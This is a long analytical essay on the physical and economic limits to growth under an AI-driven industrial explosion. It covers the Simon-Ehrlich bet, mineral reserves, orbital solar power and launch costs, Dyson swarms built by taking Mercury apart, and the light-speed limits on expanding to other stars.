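The economist Julian Simon thought human ingenuity would keep making resources more plentiful. In 1980 he offered a bet to the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected population growth to make them scarce. Ehrlich could choose any raw materials and any period longer than a year. He and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose ten years and five metals: chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. The bet covered $200 worth of each metal. If the inflation-adjusted price of the basket rose, Simon would pay the difference, and if it fell, Ehrlich would pay.

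All five metals became cheaper, according to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025). Tin and tungsten fell by more than 60%, copper by around 20%, and nickel and chromium only slightly. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Human Progress' *Luck or Insight?* puts the fall in the real price of the basket at 36%, which would mean a payment of only $360. Inflation probably explains the gap, since $360 in 1980 had the same buying power as about $570 in 1990.

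Simon had some luck. If the bet had ended a year earlier, chromium and nickel would have been more expensive than at the start. *Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) treats the bet as a short sale, in which someone sells borrowed goods and hopes to buy them back for less. Simon could win at most the value of the basket, but his possible losses were unlimited. A basket of many more materials would have been a better test, because five prices can easily move against a general trend.

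Researchers have since worked out who would have won the bet at other times. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) checked every ten-year and 25-year period from 1900 to 2008. Human Progress extended the data to 2019 and measured prices by how long a blue-collar worker had to work to buy the metals.

| Study | Periods | Price measured in | Simon wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our World in Data | Each decade since 1900, one metal at a time | Dollars, after inflation | About half |
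| Kiel and colleagues | 99 ten-year periods | Dollars, after inflation | 38.4% |
| Kiel and colleagues | 84 periods of 25 years | Dollars, after inflation | 40.5% |
| Human Progress | 110 ten-year periods | Hours of work | 54.2% |
| Human Progress, without war years | 73 ten-year periods | Hours of work | 69.9% |

These percentages are less precise than they look because the periods overlap. A single boom can affect many periods, and a little over a century contains only about eleven separate decades. The 1980s were among the 15 worst periods for Ehrlich's side, and 1998 to 2008 was the best. In Econlib's *A Longer-Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet*, the economist David Henderson says he offered Paul Krugman a similar bet in 1997 and got no answer. If Krugman had accepted and chosen the same five metals, Henderson would probably have lost.

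Hours of work are a poor measure of scarcity. By Human Progress's own figures, the dollar price of the basket rose 30-fold between 1900 and 2019, about as much as consumer prices in general. Almost all of the 87% fall in hours therefore came from higher wages rather than from metal becoming cheaper relative to other goods. Because the measure depends on wages, it would be meaningless in an economy without workers.

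Leaving out the war years is also hard to justify. The contract cancelled the bet only if the United States was at war on one day in September 1990. Human Progress also leaves out the years of the War on Terror, which removes much of a boom driven more by Chinese demand than by any American war.

The long-run price matters more than the score, because worsening scarcity should have raised it. Our World in Data finds that the five metals cost about as much now as in 1900, after inflation, although the world produces 40 times as much copper (5.3 doublings) and 250 times as much nickel (8 doublings). It also cites research that finds no overall trend in mineral prices since 1840.

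In *What Drives Mineral Commodity Prices?*, Capliez, Grekou and colleagues (2026) studied why the prices of up to 65 minerals have changed since 1900. They used a statistical model to separate the effects of changes in supply, in the world economy and in demand for each mineral. Demand for the particular mineral mattered most. Supply mattered less, and its influence tended to shrink over time. They found little support for the view that growing scarcity has driven prices. Higher prices also raised output only a little in the short run.

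### Minerals that did run out

Natural cryolite, a compound of sodium, aluminium and fluorine, is the clearest exception to MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim. Since the late 1880s, smelters have dissolved alumina in molten cryolite to make aluminium, because alumina on its own melts only above 2,000°C. Miners worked the one large deposit, at Ivittuut in south-west Greenland, from the 1850s and had exhausted it by the time the mine closed in 1987.

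Miners used up the valuable natural cryolite, but this hardly affected aluminium smelters because factories had long been making synthetic cryolite from fluorspar, a much more common mineral. The world now makes over four times as much aluminium as it did in 1987. Smelters also lose little cryolite, because they use it only to dissolve the alumina. Chemists can make cryolite because it is a compound of common elements, but they cannot make copper, which is itself an element.

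Individual places run out of minerals much more often. Nauru, a Pacific island of 21 km², began exporting phosphate for fertiliser in 1907, and in the 1970s it was among the richest countries per person. By about 2000, miners had taken most of the phosphate they could easily reach. They left some 80% of the island as bare limestone pinnacles, and the government was close to bankruptcy. Farmers elsewhere could buy phosphate from countries with far larger deposits, such as Morocco, but that remedy works only as long as other places still have ore.

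In Minnesota's iron ranges, only the best ore ran low. By the 1950s, steelmakers had used up most of the rich ore that they could ship straight from the pit, so they turned to taconite, which contains about half as much iron. Edward Davis of the University of Minnesota had begun working on taconite in the 1910s, and the first large plants opened in the mid-1950s. Development took about four decades, but companies had little reason to hurry while rich ore lasted.

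### How prices add to reserves

When a mineral becomes scarce, its price rises. Simon expected people to respond by using less of it, looking for new deposits, inventing substitutes and recycling. A higher price also makes poorer rock profitable to mine, so it counts as reserves, and better methods do the same without a price rise.

Reserves are therefore more like a shop's stock than like everything the shop could order. Drilling costs money, and Philibert and Arndt explain that an experienced geoscientist has to confirm a company's reserves and can face legal action over the estimate. A company has little reason to pay for drilling and confirmation decades before it needs the ore.

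Copper reserves tripled between 1995 and 2023, but companies added even more than this increase because they also replaced what was mined. Reserves started at 325 million tonnes, or 31 years of production at the 1995 rate, and miners extracted roughly 460 million tonnes over the period. Reserves still ended at about a billion tonnes, or 43 years of production at a much higher rate. Companies must therefore have added about 1.1 billion tonnes, over three times the initial reserves.

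INET Oxford's *Peak everything*, a seminar on research into more than 100 commodities since 1957, makes a similar case from the ratio of reserves to production. The researchers found little evidence that the world was running out of anything. However, the ratio is a weak test because, if companies add reserves only to cover the next few decades, it can stay at 40 years while the amount left in the ground keeps falling. The ratio would start to drop only once exploration was already failing.

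### A century of doublings in a few years

Copper output has doubled a little more than five times since 1900. An industrial explosion that doubled output every year would repeat that growth in a little over five years. Starting from today's level, mines would extract 33 million tonnes in the first year, 66 million in the second and 530 million in the fifth. Between 1995 and 2023, companies added an average of about 40 million tonnes a year to copper reserves. To keep reserves from shrinking, they would have to add copper 13 times as fast by the fifth year.

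Prices might not rise early enough for companies to respond in time. In the past, a shortage could push up the price for ten years while companies explored and built mines. Capliez and colleagues found that output responds weakly at first, which suggests that a sudden boom in demand would mostly raise prices, and much of the extra metal would arrive later.

The usual reply is that AI would speed up discovery and substitution too. An economy eight times larger could run eight times as many drilling rigs, and AI systems could look for substitutes before any shortage began. Extra machines help more with large tasks, such as drilling, than with tasks that require waiting, such as testing whether a new alloy corrodes.

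MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to fit a century of technological progress into ten years or less, with smaller gains in fields that depend on slow experiments. If progress were exactly ten times faster, the advances that accompanied the doublings in copper production since 1900 would take about twelve years. If production doubled every year, those advances would be needed within five or six years. New methods would therefore arrive at about half the necessary speed, unless progress were more than ten times faster, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think possible.

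Murphy, whose argument about waste heat sets a ceiling on growth, objects that past success is a poor guide because people use the easiest deposits first. He adds that one windfall like fossil fuels does not guarantee another, and that no new source of energy has appeared in fifty years. His point about deposits matters more here than his point about energy, which matters little because sunlight could replace fossil fuels.

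Miners have been moving to poorer deposits for the whole period, but the energy needed per tonne of copper was about the same in 2010 as in 1930. Depletion raises costs only when methods stop improving fast enough to offset it. Philibert and Arndt cite an estimate that mining is about one third efficient on average, so miners could cut their energy use by at most a factor of three. That would offset a fall in ore grade from today's 0.58% to about 0.2%, which is only twice the mineralogical barrier of 0.1%.

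Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for judging whether a run of successes will continue, gives a rough idea of how much the record proves. After *n* successes and no failures, the chance that the next *m* attempts will all succeed is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

Copper output has doubled five times since 1900 without the ore running out. Based on that record alone, the chance of seven more doublings, slightly over a hundredfold increase, is 6/13, or 46%. For nickel, whose output has doubled eight times, the chance is 9/16, or 56%. These estimates use only the number of past doublings, so they ignore what geologists know about rock and what AI might change. Adding other minerals to the record would help less than their number suggests, because they all went through the same century of fairly slow growth. The case for iron and aluminium depends much less on history, because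 geologists already know of enough taconite, clay and other rock to supply most or all of the seven doublings.

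## Solar power gathered in space

On Earth, waste heat would stop growth after about ten doublings of energy use, even if ore were plentiful. Growth could go much further in space. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, some 2.2 billion times what the Earth intercepts and 1.9 × 10¹³ times the 20 TW that people use today. Energy use could therefore double 44 times before it equalled the Sun's whole output.

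### The billionfold claim

MacAskill and Moorhouse write that solar farms in space "could capture over a billion times as much energy again". Their footnote uses today's primary energy as the baseline, although "again" might suggest the hundredfold increase on Earth described in the previous sentence. The claim holds against today's primary energy, since capturing 0.1% of the Sun's output at 10% efficiency would give 3.8 × 10²² watts, the 31 doublings counted earlier. It would not hold against the hundredfold level, which the farms would exceed by a factor of only 19 million.

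How much of this power industry could use depends on where the industry is.

| Where industry uses the power | Doublings from 20 TW | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| On the ground, with power beamed down | about 10 | Physics: the Earth can radiate only so much heat |
| Around the Earth, out to geostationary orbit | at most 16.5 | Physics: only so much sunlight passes that close to the Earth |
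| Around the Sun, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's footnote | 31 | Engineering: how many collectors industry can build |
| Around the Sun, catching all its light at one-third efficiency | 42.5 | Physics for the sunlight, engineering for the efficiency |
| Around the Sun, catching all its light without loss | 44 | Physics: the Sun's output |

Satellites in geostationary orbit, 36,000 km up, stay above one spot on the equator. The second row is for 25%-efficient panels that fill the disc inside that orbit, except where they would shade the Earth. Panels packed that densely would also radiate infrared onto the Earth, so the real limit is lower.

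Reactors burning hydrogen from Jupiter could in principle exceed even the Sun's output, but nobody knows how to fuse ordinary hydrogen in a reactor.

### Beaming power to the ground

A solar power satellite would turn sunlight into electricity and the electricity into microwaves. A receiver on the ground would turn the microwaves back into electricity. Each step loses some power. In a 1975 laboratory test, engineers recovered 54% of the electricity they put into a microwave beam.

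A square metre of solar panel in orbit receives 1,361 watts of sunlight and, at 25% efficiency, generates 340 watts. If 54% of that reached the grid, the panel would deliver about 184 watts day and night, compared with an average of 40 watts from the same panel at a sunny site on the ground. A beam tens of thousands of kilometres long would lose more power than one in a laboratory, but even if only 27% reached the grid, the panel in orbit would deliver more than twice as much as the one on the ground.

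The receiver takes up land too. A microwave beam spreads as it travels, so a transmitter one kilometre wide in geostationary orbit would cover an area of ground about ten kilometres wide. In the late 1970s, NASA and the US Department of Energy designed a system to deliver 5 gigawatts (GW) to an oval receiver measuring 10 by 13 km. That comes to 49 watts per square metre, hardly more than solar panels would yield there. The designers kept the beam weak partly to avoid disturbing the upper atmosphere. The receiver would be an open mesh, though, so farmers could still use the land underneath.

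Beamed power also heats the Earth. The receiver immediately turns about a sixth of the beam into heat, and the rest becomes heat wherever people use it, so each watt delivered adds at least 1.2 watts of heat. That is less than half of what a reactor adds, but far more than panels on dark sea add. Supplying 2,000 TW this way would eventually warm the planet by three to four degrees. Beamed power could spare some land and remove the need for batteries, but because of this heat, it would not let industry on the ground grow past ten doublings.

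Engineers have barely tested power beaming in space. In 2023 a Caltech experiment in orbit lit two small lamps about 30 centimetres from its transmitter and sent a detectable signal to the ground. Some companies have since lost interest in beaming power to Earth. Philip Johnston, who co-founded Starcloud, says in Sequoia Capital's *Greetings, Earthlings* that he considered it but concluded that most of the energy would be lost on the way. Since data centres would have used much of the power anyway, Starcloud decided to put them in orbit. Johnston has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and his claim that most of the energy would be lost is somewhat stronger than the laboratory result supports.

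### The cost of reaching orbit

Industry in orbit would avoid the losses from beaming power to Earth and would keep its heat away from the planet, but the equipment has to be launched. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that launching a kilogram now costs about $1,500. Forethought expects Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, to greatly reduce this cost if both stages can be reused many times. It assumes that a Starship costs $90 million to build and spreads that cost over its flights.

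| Flights per booster | Flights per upper stage | Cost per flight | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $95 million | $475 |
| 10 | 1 | $41 million | $228 |
| 10 | 10 | $14 million | $93 |
| 25 | 25 | $7.6 million | $51 |
| 100 | 100 | $2.9 million | $19 |

If launches cost $250 per kilogram, solar power in orbit would cost about the same as round-the-clock solar power on the ground without a grid connection. At $100 per kilogram, a whole data centre would cost about the same in either place. Forethought estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre would cost $36.8 billion over five years with the cheapest design on the ground, and $30.3 billion in orbit if launches cost $50 per kilogram and the equipment is much lighter. Chips account for $25.6 billion of each total, so even under those conditions, moving to orbit would save less than a fifth.

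If robots built the rockets, energy would be a better measure than dollars. Starship burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane to lift 150 tonnes, or about 330 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram of cargo. In Forethought's slower scenario, 1,095 launches carry 4 GW of computing into orbit, or 24 watts per kilogram. At that ratio, the equipment would take more than five months to generate as much energy as its launch used. If orbital industry doubled every year, rocket fuel alone would use about 30% of its power. Making the methane from air and water would take even more energy.

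Using 20 TW in orbit, as much power as the world uses today, would take about 5.5 million such launches. If the equipment lasted five years, maintaining it would take 3,000 launches a day. The rockets would burn more than a third as much methane as the world's gas wells now produce. An industrial explosion might manage this much or twice as much, but not many doublings of it.

Large-scale industry in space would therefore need materials from somewhere other than Earth. Escaping the Earth's gravity takes 63 MJ per kilogram, compared with 2.8 MJ for the Moon's. The Moon also has no air to slow a launch, so an electric track could throw cargo into space without rockets. The cost of launching from Earth is an engineering limit that factories on the Moon could largely avoid. Lunar rock is rich in oxygen, silicon, iron and aluminium but contains very little carbon or hydrogen. Nobody has yet refined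 metal on an industrial scale on the Moon or in orbit.

### Cooling and repairs

Equipment in space, like the Earth, can cool only by radiating heat. In Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026), Ariel Ekblaw, co-founder of Rendezvous Robotics, compares servers in orbit to "little volcanoes". The radiators on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts per kilogram, but they date from the 1990s and run cold. Forethought thinks warmer carbon-fibre panels could shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, which would make cooling only 2 to 5% of a data centre's cost. Prototypes of such materials exist, but nobody has flown radiators that light at the necessary size.

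Heavy industry might be easier to cool than computing. A radiator at 1,000 K sheds over a hundred times as much heat per square metre as one at 300 K. A smelter could release its waste heat at such temperatures, but chips slow down or fail above about 85°C.

Repairs are a bigger worry for computing. Technicians can replace dead chips on the ground, but chips that fail in orbit stay dead, and the panels and radiators that served them go to waste. Based on failures in a Meta data centre, Forethought assumes that 9% of chips fail each year, so 38% would be dead after five years. It therefore adds 38% to the cost of launch and of everything except the chips. That may be too much, since the average loss over the five years is about 20%. But a commenter in an online discussion titled *will we really put data centers in space* objects that chips may well fail faster in space than on the ground.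 Robots able to build factories could presumably also replace chips, so this problem would probably not last in an industrial explosion.

### Orbital projects in late 2026

SpaceX has by far the largest plan, a network called Starmind with up to a million satellites carrying AI chips. About 17,000 satellites now operate in all orbits combined. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) conditionally approved Starmind on 25 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026). SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and all of them by 2040. The approval covers only certain backup and emergency radio links, according to TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*. SpaceX must also file a further plan for avoiding debris before using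 orbits above 600 km.

SpaceX hopes to launch the first Starmind satellites in the third quarter of 2027, according to Mediasat's *SpaceX Gets Approval to Launch 1 Million Data Center Satellites* (2026). Google and Starcloud have already launched experimental AI satellites. Starcloud's weighed 60 kilograms and carried a single Nvidia chip.

Starship's progress matters more than the licence. When Forethought published its estimates in May 2026, SpaceX had reused a booster but had never recovered an upper stage for reuse. SpaceX caught an upper stage in mid-November, according to Freedom Bunker's *FCC Clears Musk's Million-Satellite AI Empire In Heavens As Dems Signal Moratoriums* (2026). Reaching $93 per kilogram would require each upper stage to fly about ten times with little repair between flights.

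Monitorul de Galati's *SpaceX vrea să lanseze până la un milion de sateliţi*, a Romanian newspaper report, describes each satellite as 70 to 75 metres long, generating up to 250 kilowatts, with about 110 square metres of two-sided radiator. These figures are not quite consistent, because to shed 250 kilowatts from that area the radiator would have to run at about 100°C, which is too hot for today's chips. At 60°C it would shed about 150 kilowatts. The satellites may run well below their peak most of the time, or the radiator may be larger than reported.

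Even at full power, a million of these satellites would generate 0.25 TW, just over 1% of the energy people use now. At 24 watts per kilogram, each would weigh about ten tonnes, and putting them all in orbit would take nearly 70,000 launches. Replacing them every five years would require 37 launches a day, while current approvals allow Starship 145 a year. The projects of 2026 will test launch, power and cooling in orbit, but they are too small to have much effect on the number of doublings left.

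### A swarm of collectors around the Sun

Industry would have to spread around the Sun to get anywhere near a billionfold increase in output. The usual design is a Dyson swarm, a huge number of separate collectors, each in its own orbit. Because the collectors aren't joined together, they could be thin and weak, whereas a solid shell around the Sun would have to withstand enormous forces.

A sphere around the Sun at the Earth's distance has an area of 2.8 × 10²³ square metres. Covering it with collectors that weigh one kilogram per square metre would take 2.8 × 10²³ kilograms of material, or 85% of Mercury's mass. Collectors closer to the Sun receive stronger light, so they need less area. The table gives the material needed as a share of Mercury's mass.

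| Weight of collectors per square metre | All sunlight, at the Earth's distance | All sunlight, at Mercury's distance | 0.1% of sunlight, at the Earth's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 kg | 330% | 50% | 0.33% |
| 1 kg | 85% | 13% | 0.085% |
| 0.1 kg | 8.5% | 1.3% | 0.0085% |

MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate requires only the amount in the right-hand column. At one kilogram per square metre, that is about an eighth of the material in the asteroid belt, so reaching 31 doublings would not require dismantling a planet.

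At the rate Binder's ground-based solar system uses copper, however, a swarm producing 3.8 × 10²² watts would need about 25 times as much copper as the Earth's continental crust contains, so engineers would have to build it almost entirely from common elements such as iron, silicon, aluminium and magnesium.

### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known plan for a complete swarm comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*. They were writing about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have seen no sign of aliens. They argue that a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within reach using about six hours of its star's output, which a swarm would collect. They call their method exploratory engineering: working out what known physics allows and what future engineers might plausibly build.

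They choose Mercury because it is close to the Sun and rich in metal. Half of its mass would become collectors weighing 3.92 kilograms per square metre. That is as heavy as an iron sheet half a millimetre thick, so they expect most of the area to be much thinner film on a stiff frame. Mirrors would focus sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells.

Work would begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. These would power machines that dig up rock and launch it into space, where factories would turn it into solar collectors. The collectors would beam power back to Mercury, so the machines could launch more rock and the number of collectors would grow faster. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the collected sunlight arrives at Mercury as usable power, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, and that turning the material into a working collector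 takes five years.

At Mercury's distance, a square metre receives about 9,100 watts, so about 300 watts would go into lifting. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes 9 MJ. In a year, each square metre of collector could therefore lift about 1,060 kilograms, half of it usable, which is enough for 135 square metres of new collector. The five-year wait reduces the growth rate from 135 a year to about 0.98, according to the earlier formula for construction delays, or a doubling every eight and a half months.

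Growing from one square kilometre to the full swarm would take 55 doublings, or about 39 years at that pace. Armstrong and Sandberg's simulation takes 31 years and 85 days. Its figure is lower because it ends when the last material leaves Mercury, five years before the last collectors start work, and because the planet's gravity weakens as it shrinks. Most of the mass would leave in the final four years.

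Armstrong and Sandberg say the details hardly matter as long as the feedback loop works, and the formula mostly supports this. If lifting took ten times as much energy, the swarm would still double every 13 or 14 months. The delay matters more, since cutting it from five years to one would shorten each doubling to a little over two months. Their five-year figure is a guess, because nobody has built such a factory. They also assume that machines can do any task people can, including copying themselves on a planet without air or water.

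### Heat on Mercury

Waste heat is a more serious problem. By the end, the swarm would be sending Mercury about 1.7 TW per square metre of the planet's surface, so twelve square metres would receive as much power as humanity now uses. Armstrong and Sandberg mention cooling the planet's core as a worry but leave heat out of the timetable.

thequantummilkman's blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that Mercury's surface would reach about 97,000 K if all the Sun's power became heat there. Iron and rock melt at around 2,000 K, and even the most heat-resistant known material melts at around 4,000 K. The launch machinery could therefore use only as much power as the surface could radiate without getting hot enough to melt the machinery. Pulling Mercury apart takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, and dividing that by the power available at each temperature gives the following times.

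| Surface temperature | Years if half the power lifts material | Years if a tenth does |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 14,000 | 120,000 |
| 2,000 K | 850 | 7,700 |
| 3,000 K | 170 | 1,500 |
| 4,000 K | 53 | 480 |

The right-hand column uses Armstrong and Sandberg's own efficiency and is somewhat too pessimistic, because some of the remaining power would go into chemical processing rather than heat. Either way, 31 years looks unrealistic for the whole planet. As thequantummilkman shows, storing the heat inside Mercury would not help, because rock conducts heat very slowly. Even if the heat spread evenly, the Sun's full output would melt the planet in a few hours.

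This objection applies much less to a partial swarm. At 1,000 K, with half the power used for lifting, machines could launch about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year. If half of that mass were usable, launching enough for a swarm that catches 0.1% of sunlight would take 22 years, even with collectors as heavy as Armstrong and Sandberg assume. With collectors weighing one kilogram per square metre, it would take less than six years. Heat therefore doesn't rule out 31 doublings, although it would prevent machines from finishing a complete swarm from Mercury in a few decades.

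Using asteroids would also avoid much of the problem, because many small bodies have more surface to radiate heat from than one large one, and little gravity to overcome. A participant in an online discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future* rebuilt Armstrong and Sandberg's model to test the use of asteroids and of orbits closer to the Sun, and thinks Mercury is unlikely to be disassembled. But the asteroid belt has less than 1% of Mercury's mass, so collectors made from it could weigh no more than about 9 grams per square metre if they were to catch all the Sun's light at the Earth's distance.

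People on Earth would have good reason to oppose a complete swarm. If it were inside the Earth's orbit, it would absorb the sunlight and give off the energy as infrared. The planet might stay about as warm as it is now, but plants would have no light. Operators could leave a gap for the Earth, losing less than a billionth of the power, but everyone would then depend on them to keep it open. A swarm that caught only 0.1% of sunlight would hardly be noticeable.

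MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest limits on claiming resources in space, such as requiring United Nations approval. These might take effect once the space economy reached 1% of the size of the Earth's. Such rules could stop growth long before it reached physical limits.

### Beyond the solar system

Inside the solar system, distance hardly slows exponential growth. Light takes about four hours to travel from the Sun to Neptune, and cargo takes months or years. But once a swarm of solar collectors had captured all the Sun's light, further growth in solar power would require collecting light from other stars, and nothing can reach them faster than light.

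After *t* years, ships travelling at the speed of light *c* could have reached at most a sphere of radius *ct*, with volume

*V* = (4/3) π (*ct*)³.

The number of stars within reach therefore grows no faster than the cube of the time since the first ships left. The growth rate of *t*³ is 3/*t*, so the number would grow by at most 3% a year after a hundred years and at most 0.3% a year after a thousand.

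An economy growing exponentially would almost immediately need more stars than it could reach. If it used all the power of one star and doubled every year, it would need 1,024 stars after ten years, but only about a dozen lie within ten light years. Even at the speed of light, which no engineering can exceed, reaching 1,024 stars would take around 40 years. Most of the galaxy's stars also lie in a disc roughly a thousand light years thick, so once ships had reached its top and bottom, growth would slow, and the number of stars reached would rise with about the square of time.

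The expansion of the universe also limits the total, because it carries distant galaxies away faster than any ship could follow. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes launched now could eventually reach 116 million galaxies if they travel at half the speed of light, and 4.1 billion if they travel at 99% of it.

Those 4.1 billion galaxies amount to 32 doublings beyond our own. Our galaxy's roughly 250 billion stars would add 38 doublings beyond the Sun if each shone as brightly as the Sun, but most are much dimmer. With the 44 doublings within the solar system, the total is about 114. These doublings could not all happen at one a year, which would take little more than a century, because light needs tens of thousands of years to cross the galaxy and the probes would take billions of years to reach the most distant galaxies.
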